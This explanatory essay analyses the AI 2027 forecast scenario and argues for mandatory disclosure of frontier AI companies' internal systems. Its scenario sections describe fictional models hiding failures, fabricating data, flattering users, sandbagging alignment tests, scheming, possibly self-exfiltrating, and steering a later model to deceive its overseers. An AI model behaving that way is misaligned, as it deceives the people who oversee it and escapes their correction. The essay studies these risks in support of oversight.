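# The secret superhuman coder in AI 2027 and the case for mandatory disclosure

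## The AI 2027 scenario and the terms it uses

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecasts the near future of artificial intelligence in the form of a story. It follows a fictional American company that uses AI systems to speed up its own research, until the systems can do nearly all of that research themselves. The story raises the question of whether anyone outside an AI company would know if it built a system that could automate its research. Its authors argue that companies should have to tell the public what their internal systems can do.

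In a real case from late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, had close access to Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to judge how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said this information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Outsiders therefore know the conclusions but have to take much of the supporting evidence on trust, and they know the conclusions only because Anthropic let the evaluators in.

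### Authors and method

Four people did the forecasting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a rougher scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs and models that reason in written steps, though the team concedes that he also got many things wrong. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their material in a livelier style.

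The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They wrote the "race" ending first, then added a "slowdown" branch from roughly the same premises because they also wanted a more hopeful outcome. AI 2027 recommends neither ending and states that its goal was predictive accuracy. The draft drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing sessions that simulate how the development of advanced AI might go, and on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance or technical work. The AI Futures Project also offered critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have changed the scenario substantially, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

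AI 2027 gives exact dates and quantities because vague claims about the future are hard to check afterwards. This exactness doesn't show how confident the authors are. Through the end of 2026, their forecasts mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI in the story begins to speed up AI research, the trends change, and the authors are much less confident in their numbers. In the story, AIs take one year to go from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, but the authors think this could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster. Most of the secrecy in the story occurs in this less certain period after 2026.

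### The companies, and internal deployment

AI 2027 calls the leading American company OpenBrain, a fictional name used to avoid singling out a real firm, and places the other companies 3 to 9 months behind it. China's leading company is called DeepCent. In mid-2026 it trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months and is short of chips, as the whole of China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant computing power. OpenBrain focuses on AIs that are good at AI research because it expects that the more of its research it can automate, the faster it will pull away from its American and Chinese competitors.

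This strategy depends on internal deployment, which means a company's use of an AI model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can use the model. In late 2025, only OpenBrain has its model Agent-1, which it uses for research and keeps improving. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to the public in early 2026, after several competitors' models have caught up with its previous one, and continues to use it internally. Internal deployment therefore need not be secret. Any AI company that uses its own products practises it, even if the public knows all about the model.

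### The superhuman coder

A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a research supplement to AI 2027, defines the term formally. The company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing budget, and the agents must complete AI research coding tasks at 30 times human speed on average. A company with 1,000 research engineers would need to be able to run 30,000 agents, which together would do the coding of 900,000 people.

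Coding here covers building and running an experiment. It does not cover having the idea or deciding which experiments deserve the computing time, an ability the authors call "research taste", so a company could own a superhuman coder and still need its scientists. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, another of the supplements, defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that can do the whole of the best researcher's job, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. In 2026 the authors have mostly forecast a third milestone, the automated coder, which they define as reached when the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

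The case for a superhuman coder in early 2027 starts from METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AIs can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The horizon doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2024 and every 4 months from then on. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AIs could complete software tasks that take a person years, with 80 per cent reliability. AI 2027 then allows for the gaps between METR's tasks and real engineering work. The blogger titotal published a long critique of this timelines model, and its authors conceded, among other things, that a graph they had circulated did not show a typical run of the model. They replaced the curve in December 2025.

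### The progress multiplier

The progress multiplier is the number of times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than it would without. In early 2026 OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5, so a week of research with AI yields as much as 1.5 weeks without it.

The multiplier in AI 2027 measures only how much faster algorithms improve. AI 2027 divides AI progress into more computing power, which makes models stronger at higher cost, and better algorithms, which give more ability for the same cost or the same ability for less. It assumes that algorithms supply about half of all current progress, so a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up only that half and raises the overall pace by about a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25). Saying that overall progress is 1.5 times as fast is therefore a stronger claim than saying that the multiplier is 1.5, though the two are easy to confuse.

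The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to run, so even an enormous supply of coding labour has a limited effect on it. AI 2027 estimates that a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running at 30 times normal speed, would raise the multiplier only to about 4, because research would then be short of other things, such as computing power and good judgement about what to try.

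The multiplier is also a relative speed, so a high multiplier brings progress sooner without changing what is possible in a field. AI 2027 gives the example of a research field in which the cost of training a GPT-4-class model halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but not for long. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after 5 to 10 years, the AIs would run into them after 18 to 37 days.

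Measuring the multiplier in a real company is hard because it requires an estimate of how fast the research would have gone without AI. Estimates vary widely even for coding uplift, a simpler quantity that measures how much AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compares a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 with a survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Lifland et al. suspect that the Anthropic staff overestimated, and Kokotajlo settled on 2. The multiplier should be lower than coding uplift because coding is only one part of the research. Outsiders can learn little about either from a company's published products.

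### Misalignment

A model is misaligned when its goals or habits differ from those its developer tried to train into it. AI 2027 traces the problem to how companies train models. A developer first trains a very large neural network to predict internet text, which gives it wide knowledge and the ability to imitate all kinds of writers. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and leaves it with tendencies that happen to earn good marks, such as presenting its results in the best possible light. OpenBrain also has a written specification of how its models should behave, which combines broad aims (assist the user, don't break the law) with a long list of specific rules. The company uses other AIs to drill the model in this specification.

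OpenBrain cannot check whether this has worked. Its researchers can observe the model in the situations they think to test, but there a model committed to honesty looks the same as one that has learned to be honest only about what its testers can verify. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need interpretability, the science of reading a network's inner workings, which in the story is not good enough yet.

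A model can be misaligned without being hostile. Agent-1 tells researchers what they want to hear, and in a few artificial demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed at a task so that it will get a better rating. Both behaviors depart from what OpenBrain tried to teach it. Any user may come across such faults in a public model, but if the model is not public, only the company's staff and anyone else it gives access can find them.

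### How the forecast has held up

In April 2025 the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the events they describe, but their medians, the dates by which they gave those events an even chance of happening, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts the median for AGI (AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually everything) at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

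AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put actual progress at 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue had slightly beaten the prediction, while scores on a leading coding test had fallen well short. The paper also found the race among the top American companies closer than expected, with a lead of 0 to 2 months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent.

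The latest update, of 10 November 2026, followed METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress, and they see a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

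They wrote the update in a hurry and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors. The update also relies more on METR's report than on any other source, and the public cannot see most of the evidence behind that report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

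## What the fictional company hides, from whom and for how long

OpenBrain keeps three kinds of secret in AI 2027, and they are easy to confuse. It has models that outsiders cannot use, its models have capabilities that nobody has told outsiders about, and its researchers have evidence of misalignment that outsiders have not seen.

A company can keep any one of these secrets without the others. It could announce that it had built a superhuman coder and publish the test results, but let nobody outside the company use the model. Or it could sell a model to everyone without disclosing one of the model's abilities or a worrying result from the company's own safety tests.

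The release lag is the time from a model's first use inside a company to its availability to the public. The disclosure lag is the time from when the company first sees a capability or danger to when someone tells the public. A model has one release lag but can have several disclosure lags, because the company may disclose a capability in one month and a danger much later, or never.

### January to October 2027

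OpenBrain keeps its early models private only briefly. It releases Agent-1 within months, and Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much, in late 2026. Even its contract with the Department of Defense is public at this stage, though OpenBrain does not draw attention to it.

This changes in January 2027 with Agent-2. It is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, and its research taste matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. The safety team also finds that if Agent-2 escaped and "wanted" to survive, it might be able to break into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. The tests don't establish whether it would do so. OpenBrain decides not to release the model, and restricts knowledge of its full capabilities to a silo, a small group of staff and officials.

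AI Futures Project gives the silo's make-up in a footnote. OpenBrain has 200 people in the silo: 140 from the capabilities team, 25 from security, monitoring and control, 15 from the teams that check for dangerous capabilities, 10 executives and 10 alignment researchers. The government has 50: 15 from the White House, 10 each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute. Nobody on the list comes from Congress or the courts.

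Only ten of the company's people in the silo, or one in twenty, work on alignment. They have each spent at least a year thinking about how to align superhuman systems. OpenBrain has a few more people with that experience outside the silo, and many inside it who have tested weaker models for years but only recently turned to this problem. Chinese intelligence has also had spies in the company for years, and some of them are in the silo.

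In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute. The officials are most interested in its hacking ability. That month China steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, its superhuman coder. It plans to keep the model in-house for the foreseeable future, so in April the safety team worries less about criminals misusing it and more about its goals. The team finds that Agent-3 sometimes flatters its users, covers up its failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. Before its honesty training, it also occasionally invents data. These incidents become rarer as training goes on, but the researchers cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at deceiving them. By April OpenBrain therefore has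 ambiguous evidence of misalignment, and the prevailing view in the company is that those who doubt the model is aligned have to prove their case.

By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing. The Department of Defense contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some non-Americans and some people with suspect political views. It does the same to some who sympathise with AI safety, because it fears they might become whistleblowers. AI already does so much of the work that losing these people does the company little harm.

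America's allies do not know about this. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it had defined deployment as external deployment only. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 writing the company's code therefore do not count, and OpenBrain can keep them secret from the UK without breaking its promise. The European Union does not know either, because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there.

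In July other American companies release models that approach the level Agent-2 had reached in January. Seeing that they are losing, they press for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. It responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper and still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. OpenBrain gives outside evaluators the model only a week before release. They find that, after extra training on publicly available data, it could give amateurs dangerous help with biological weapons.

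In August the White House finally gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance some useful information and limited access to Agent-3. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, and is running 300,000 copies of it. Two findings alarm the safety team. When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its performance on some alignment tasks improves, as if it had been using some of its ability to do those tasks badly. Tools that roughly read its internal activity also show it dwelling on deception and AI takeover while it works on other things. The alignment researchers set out their case in an internal memo, and the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

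In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times, which runs the story under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The article also cites evaluations of the model's abilities in persuasion and bioweapons, and its ability to automate most white-collar jobs. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team. The allies discover that they saw only glimpses of obsolete models. The government sets up a committee to run OpenBrain jointly with the company's leaders. The scenario's two endings follow from the committee's vote, which is 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

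### When the public finds out

The table follows each main system to the point where the public learns of it. The last two rows belong to different endings.

| System | Exists from | Who knows before the public | When the public learns | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | OpenBrain; the government, which has OpenBrain's assurance that the model will refuse malicious requests | Early 2026 | OpenBrain releases it |
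| Agent-2 | January 2027 | The silo of 250; Chinese spies | The story gives no date | OpenBrain never releases it; rivals release models approaching its level in July 2027 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | The silo; the President and his advisers; Chinese intelligence | July 2027, in part | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases the weaker Agent-3-mini |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | The silo; Chinese intelligence, which knows of the plans for it | October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo |
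| Agent-5 (race ending) | November 2027 | OpenBrain and the joint committee | Critics discuss it by December 2027; anyone can use it by mid-2028 | OpenBrain releases it |
| Safer-4 (slowdown ending) | April 2028 | OpenBrain and the joint committee | May 2028 | The President announces superhuman AI, and the public gets a smaller version |

Short retellings tend to obscure this timetable. The summary that AI Futures Project publishes alongside the scenario mentions the leak but leaves out Agent-3-mini, so a reader could easily conclude that the public first hears of the superhuman coder in October. In the full story, the public gets a weaker version of the coder in July, about four months late. The October leak, about a month after Agent-4 appears, reveals that this newer system exists and that there is evidence against it.

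In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours made a video version of the story. Its narrator, Aric Floyd, correctly says that when the leak came, the latest model the public knew was Agent-3-mini. He also says that the public never sees the full version of Agent-1, but in the scenario OpenBrain releases it in early 2026.

The short summary also makes the leaked evidence sound stronger than it is. In the summary, researchers discover that the AI has been lying to them about interpretability research, and this discovery leaks. In the full scenario, the October memo rests on the noise tests and the readings of internal activity, either of which could be a quirk of the model. The researchers catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies about its interpretability work only in the slowdown ending, after the committee has cut Agent-4's copies off from one another and OpenBrain has brought in several dozen outside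 specialists. So in October the public learns of a serious suspicion that OpenBrain's own staff still disagree about.

The lags in the table are approximate. AI Futures Project told a reader on the forum LessWrong that an early version of Agent-2 existed in late 2026, which would start its release lag a little earlier. The scenario's list of milestones puts the first superhuman AI researcher in August 2027, but the story introduces Agent-4 in September, so the public may hear of that capability two months late instead of one. AI Futures Project also left out smaller releases for brevity and expects a real OpenBrain to release models more often than the story shows, so the public in the story may be a little better informed than the table suggests.

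In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an AI Futures Project essay of April 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that 3 to 9 months typically passed between a frontier capability first existing and its announcement to the public. The four months between Agent-3 and Agent-3-mini fall at the short end of that range. Agent-4's lag is shorter still, but only because somebody broke the rules. OpenBrain has no plan to tell the public about Agent-4 and does not release it in either ending.

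### Why OpenBrain keeps quiet

OpenBrain says it is holding back Agent-2 because the model is dangerous. AI 2027 puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks when it describes this decision, and adds that the company in fact wants to concentrate on its internal research. A footnote adds two ordinary reasons. Further training is still improving Agent-2 a great deal, so OpenBrain has no particular reason to turn it into a product yet. Companies also often release a model a few months after getting internal results, partly because they spend time on red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses.

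These are all reasons not to let the public use Agent-2, but they do not explain why OpenBrain says nothing about what the model can do. The company could publish a description of Agent-2's abilities while it continued training the model, and a model that might copy itself onto other servers is a risk inside the company whether or not outsiders know about it.

AI 2027 explains the silence in a footnote on early 2026. AI safety researchers had for years discussed the automation of AI research as the most important dangerous capability. They worried mainly that a company would use an AI with this capability internally and speed up its research until humans could no longer follow what was happening or work out how to make it safe. OpenBrain instead cites the danger as a reason not to inform the public. Because its models are best at AI research, the public's knowledge falls furthest behind in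 the area that had worried the researchers most.

In his essay, Kokotajlo also expects the leaders of a real project to have less presentable motives. They would fear a public backlash, general chaos and competitors racing harder to catch up. Privately, they might also fear being shut down or slowed down. OpenBrain's leaders would have been right to fear at least some of this, because after the leak they face a backlash, subpoenas and a government committee with a say in how they run the company.

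The White House has its own reasons for accepting the secrecy. AI is already unpopular, and the administration believes it will lose catastrophically to China if it does not continue developing AI. In May, officials take some comfort in OpenBrain having no plans to release Agent-2 or Agent-3, because this gives them time before any job losses. By August, they are placating the public with job training and unemployment insurance while they concentrate on winning the race.

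OpenBrain releases its models mainly in response to competition. It releases Agent-1 after rivals have matched its previous model, Agent-1-mini when they seem to be catching up again, and Agent-3-mini after they have come close to Agent-2. Each time it makes public only as much as it needs to. Agent-3-mini is designed to use little computing power, so that serving the public does not take capacity away from the copies of Agent-3 doing research. By June that research produces about a year of algorithmic progress every month, so far more progress stays hidden during a four-month lag than would have in 2025.

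### Cases that test the definitions

Briefing the White House only adds people to the silo. The public learns nothing from it, so it is not a disclosure as defined here. OpenBrain briefs the executive branch because it is basically the only body that could stop the company, and because it might find out anyway and be displeased. AI 2027 presents Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided and too poorly informed to intervene. A friendly White House can also cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors.

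Kokotajlo argues in the essay that telling the President can even protect a secret. If the President first learns of a project when an insider goes public, he may become alarmed and shut it down. If he already knows and has agreed to help keep the project secret from China, he will first think of the insider as a traitor, and his staff can help to suppress or discredit the story. The scenario only partly supports this argument. After the leak, the intelligence agencies join the tech industry in insisting that America must win the arms race, but the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive and tells the public that the company was out of control until the government stepped in.

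The President's briefings also don't give him the full evidence on misalignment. By August he knows a great deal about what the models can do, but he wonders whether they are on America's side. OpenBrain reassures him that they have been extensively tested and are fully obedient. But its safety team had watched Agent-3 cover up its failures in the spring and could not be sure that the later improvement was real.

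The release of Agent-3-mini partly ends the disclosure lag for Agent-3, but not the release lag, because the public still cannot use Agent-3 itself. Anyone who tries Agent-3-mini can see that AI now writes excellent code, and OpenBrain announces that it has reached AGI. However, customers cannot work out from a cheap product how many copies of a stronger model the company is running, or how much faster its research has become. Nor would they find the evaluators' result on biological weapons through ordinary use, because the model is extremely robust to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) and the evaluators had to retrain it to get their result.

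A smaller model can mislead people as well as inform them, because they assume it shows how capable existing AI is. The Five Eyes governments are misled in the same way by the full Agent-3. They get access to it in August, about a month before Agent-4 replaces it as the most advanced model. What they learn is true but soon out of date, which is why they are so angry in October.

The slowdown ending contains a secret that fits none of the three kinds. In May 2028 the public receives a smaller version of Safer-4, and the President has announced that AI is now superhuman. Nobody tells the public that the model has instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. People can use the model and know roughly what it can do, and it is not misaligned, at least in this respect, because it is doing what its developers want. A full account of what a company hides would therefore have to include the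 instructions it gives its models.

Through its spies, China knows much of what the American public does not. Before it loses its last spy in August, it has learned what Agent-3 can do, how it works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. It has also been running its stolen copy of Agent-2 for months, while Americans have never been able to use that model. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said security staff at AI companies had told him China had probably penetrated their companies already, though he added that his team had not surveyed everybody.

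The disclosure lag continues in such a case because it depends on what the public knows. The spying weakens the excuse for secrecy, since OpenBrain cannot say that it is keeping the American public uninformed in order to keep China uninformed. The excuse does hold for the weights. After the theft, OpenBrain and the government tighten security, and China has to train its own models from then on because it gets neither Agent-3 nor Agent-4. But OpenBrain could have guarded the weights and still told the public what the models could do.

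## The argument that secret development is dangerous

Kokotajlo thinks real companies should guard a model's weights but tell the public what the model can do, as OpenBrain could have done. He argues this in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an AI Futures Project essay he published in April 2025 after keeping it in draft for about a year.

He used to believe the opposite, that openness about AGI would cause an intense race and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to take power and resources from others. He thought the best way to keep bad people from seizing power with AGI was to make sure good people built it first.

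He gives several reasons for changing his mind. He came to think that the race was largely happening anyway, so secrecy would not prevent it, and that a serious slowdown would need international agreement. He had also oversimplified openness as a single scale from publishing the weights and code to near-total secrecy. A company could instead keep the weights from terrorists while publishing what its systems can do, letting outside scientists study them, and letting anyone criticise its safety case (its documented argument, with evidence, that a system will not cause a catastrophe). He also admits he had not taken concentration of power seriously enough. He now expects events to be so chaotic that even good people will feel tempted to abuse their power.

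His argument has six premises:

1. A company may train AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task before the end of this decade.
2. By default, the company will keep that AI secret for months.
3. During those months, a few dozen people will check whether the AI is aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide what to do.
4. Such a group will probably end up trusting a misaligned system.
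5. Even an aligned system would give that group unprecedented power.
6. Publicity costs little, because rivals are racing anyway and China's government will find out.

He concludes that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and that companies should have to report publicly on their internal systems. He says he is not confident in this argument, but is more confident in it than in any particular policy.

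### Premise 1: AGI may arrive this decade

Kokotajlo thinks many people dismiss this premise only because it sounds crazy. He argues that technology has sped up economic growth many times before, and that many eminent computer scientists have thought AGI could come this century. When he splits the question into parts, such as how much computing power it would take and how fast algorithms are improving, he finds a significant chance that AGI will arrive within a few years. Forecasts based on computing power have also done surprisingly well so far.

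A critic could accept this argument and still expect slower change. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks AI 2027's dates were too early and that AI progress is more likely to stay on the trend METR measured than to accelerate sharply beyond it. Kokotajlo agreed that the dates were a bit too early, but he did not expect the situation to look very different a few years later.

The argument depends more on what the AI can do than on when it arrives. An AI that could take over AI research would create the danger Kokotajlo describes even if it were mediocre at other work.

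### Premise 2: its developer will keep it secret for months

Kokotajlo expects the gap between a capability's existence and its announcement, which he put at 3 to 9 months in 2025, to get longer. He thinks companies will improve their security, divide their staff into tighter silos and need fewer people. He contrasts an AGI project with two Google projects: Dragonfly, a planned censored search engine for China, and Maven, which was meant to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Humans had to do the work on those projects, whereas AGI could do much of its own development.

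He acknowledges that he could be wrong. If training AGI required millions of conversations with customers, for example, a company could hardly hide it. Competing companies may also release models too quickly for any of them to keep a large advance secret, as Barak expects.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project essay doubted that the secret would be worth much. The commenter argued that progress is almost predictable and that everyone knows the next steps are longer tasks, better memory and fewer hallucinations, so anyone who heard that a company was 3 to 9 months ahead could guess what it was ahead on.

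An outsider who correctly guessed the direction of AI progress would still not know how far the company had got. They could not tell a progress multiplier of 2 from one of 10, or know what the safety team had found. In AI 2027, the most alarming part of the October leak is the evidence of misalignment, which nobody could have inferred from a trend.

### Premise 3: a few dozen people will check it, and a few more will decide

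OpenBrain has ten alignment researchers in its silo. Kokotajlo expects a real project to have a few dozen people responsible for finding out whether its latest AIs are trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and officials who read their reports. The leaders would decide which concerns to take seriously and which solutions cost too much. They would also have to decide whether the AI may ever lie for the greater good, and whose side it should take if the company and the government come into conflict. They might have to choose between a powerful system and a weaker, more expensive one whose thinking they could monitor.

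Before the first atomic test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life on Earth. They did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects equally high-stakes arguments inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, makes a similar argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, under the heading "Ten people on the inside". If AI moves as fast as it does in the story, he argues, there will be no time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation. Safety will depend on how much the company's leaders care about it, how skilled the alignment team is, and how much ordinary employees grumble or revolt. He therefore suggests that safety-minded people should perhaps join AI companies instead of leaving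 them, though he says he has not checked this idea with experts. He also thinks involving anyone beyond the ten insiders could bring large gains. If companies published their safety cases, the number of people examining their plans would rise from tens to hundreds.

A government could widen the group without telling the public, by giving more experts security clearances or sending independent evaluators into the companies. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside the leading companies, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

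The slowdown ending of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario, suggests that outside specialists could make development safer even while working in secret. In the story, they increase OpenBrain's alignment expertise fivefold and reduce groupthink. They also help catch Agent-4 in lies, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut it down. However, OpenBrain invites them only after the leak, when the public is furious and the committee has voted to slow down. Kokotajlo doubts that the White House would bring in many outsiders by default, because each one might leak.

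*Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR evaluator in July 2026, describes the difficulties real evaluators face. METR questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for its Frontier Risk Report. Each question had to have an obvious connection to misalignment, so the team had to plan its argument before seeing the evidence and was unlikely to discover problems it had not anticipated. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared.

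For months, only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When a wider range of colleagues could, they raised many new points. In METR's first exercise with an evaluator embedded in a company, information was restricted to one employee, who avoided revealing it in meetings with his own manager for three weeks. A friend of the evaluator compared the questionnaires to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

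The evaluator still thinks that third-party auditing can accomplish a lot, especially if more evaluators work inside the companies. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the AI 2027 team's 2026 proposals, is less optimistic about arrangements that exclude the public. If only officials see the evidence, they have to rely on technical advice from employees of the companies they are trying to regulate. Sharing the evidence with academics and rival companies helps, because rivals have an incentive to point out each other's recklessness. But the government might choose the wrong experts, and all the companies would still be biased against rules for the whole industry. If the evidence is public, anyone can analyze the risks, and officials can draw on all the analyses.

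The plan also acknowledges that a company may avoid research that would produce embarrassing results, such as tests for misbehaviour, if it cannot hide the results. It might do that research if only a few auditors and other companies would see them.

Cleared experts with good access could therefore fix much of the shortage of people looking for misalignment. But they could not make executives or officials act on what they found, and if they had to keep their findings secret, nobody outside would know if those leaders ignored a warning.

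### Premise 4: such a group will probably trust a misaligned system

Kokotajlo predicts that the most likely result of secret development is a broadly superhuman AI that is misaligned while the people in charge believe it is aligned. He singles out alignment failures that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once AIs are more capable than humans and have wide access and responsibility, he argues, even one such failure could be catastrophic. He expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few.

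He compares this with rocket science. SpaceX can simulate a Starship launch in detail using well-understood laws of physics, yet its rockets kept blowing up. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals training will give a network, and they cannot reliably measure those goals afterwards. The people in charge would also be motivated to believe they had not been taking huge risks.

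The rough odds he gives in a footnote are hard to use. He describes five types of misalignment, whose chances add up to 45 per cent. He assigns another 35 per cent to a "type 0" and 15 per cent to a "type 6" without defining either, and the total is only 95 per cent. One of the five types is a system that works exactly as its creators wished but reflects their selfishness or recklessness, which is closer to the danger in premise 5.

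Barak objects that each model should be better aligned than the last if the developers do their job right. He also expects several companies to release many models in quick succession, with smaller differences between one model and the next than the story shows.

Kokotajlo answers that developers do not have perfect tests for alignment and probably won't for some time. Their tests will catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others, possibly very serious ones. If each model did better on the tests than the last, apparent alignment would be improving, but the kinds of misalignment that the tests miss could be getting worse.

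In its notes to AI 2027, AI Futures Project describes how a model could become misaligned during training. Early training makes the model act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Later training teaches it to succeed at long, difficult tasks, and gradually distorts what it learned before. For instance, the model may come to treat a falsehood as honest if it is just a convenient turn of phrase. In the scenario, Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 is honest only about things its training can verify, but does not plot against OpenBrain. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to scheme to achieve them. The tests used to check its behaviour are shorter and simpler than its everyday work, so it can recognise them and behave well.

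The story is not evidence that real models will develop in this way. Kokotajlo's reply to Barak shows that good test results cannot prove a model is aligned, but it does not show that hidden misalignment is growing. Barak's forecast depends on developers doing their job right, which they could confirm only by finding the faults their tests miss. More investigators would improve their chances of finding those faults, and Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying the models and their safety cases. A commenter on the LessWrong copy added that a misaligned AI would have its own reasons to prefer secrecy and might persuade executives to break earlier promises of openness.

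Barak agrees, however, that a world with no competition and only internal deployment would be risky. Oza, a commenter on the 2026 proposals, says Barak has also endorsed the push for more transparency.

The race ending of AI 2027 illustrates this premise. In it, OpenBrain's leaders are too easily convinced that they have dealt with the risk. They change the specification slightly and retrain the model, and the warning signs go away, but the misalignment remains. Agent-4 continues more cautiously and designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 ensures that the committee sees evidence that encourages trust and nothing that would make it stop. Meanwhile, the company ignores the alignment team's urgent memos, as it has ignored earlier warnings.

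The leak comes before the vote, so the public already knows about Agent-4. The race ending is therefore also a case in which publicity fails to stop a small group from making a terrible mistake. Kokotajlo accepts in the essay that the same few people would still make the decisions after disclosure, but hopes they would at least hear a wider range of views. In the story they hear those views late, when OpenBrain already depends on Agent-4 and DeepCent is two months behind. Regular disclosure from January would have given critics more time, though it might not have changed the vote.

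### Premise 5: even an aligned system would give that group unprecedented power

An aligned AI does what somebody wants, so a great deal depends on who that is. Kokotajlo thinks the people in control could train and instruct a superhuman AI to help them take over the US government and later the world. They might also do less extreme things. For example, if they feared that giving up power would put them on trial for earlier reckless decisions, they might ask their AIs how to avoid that.

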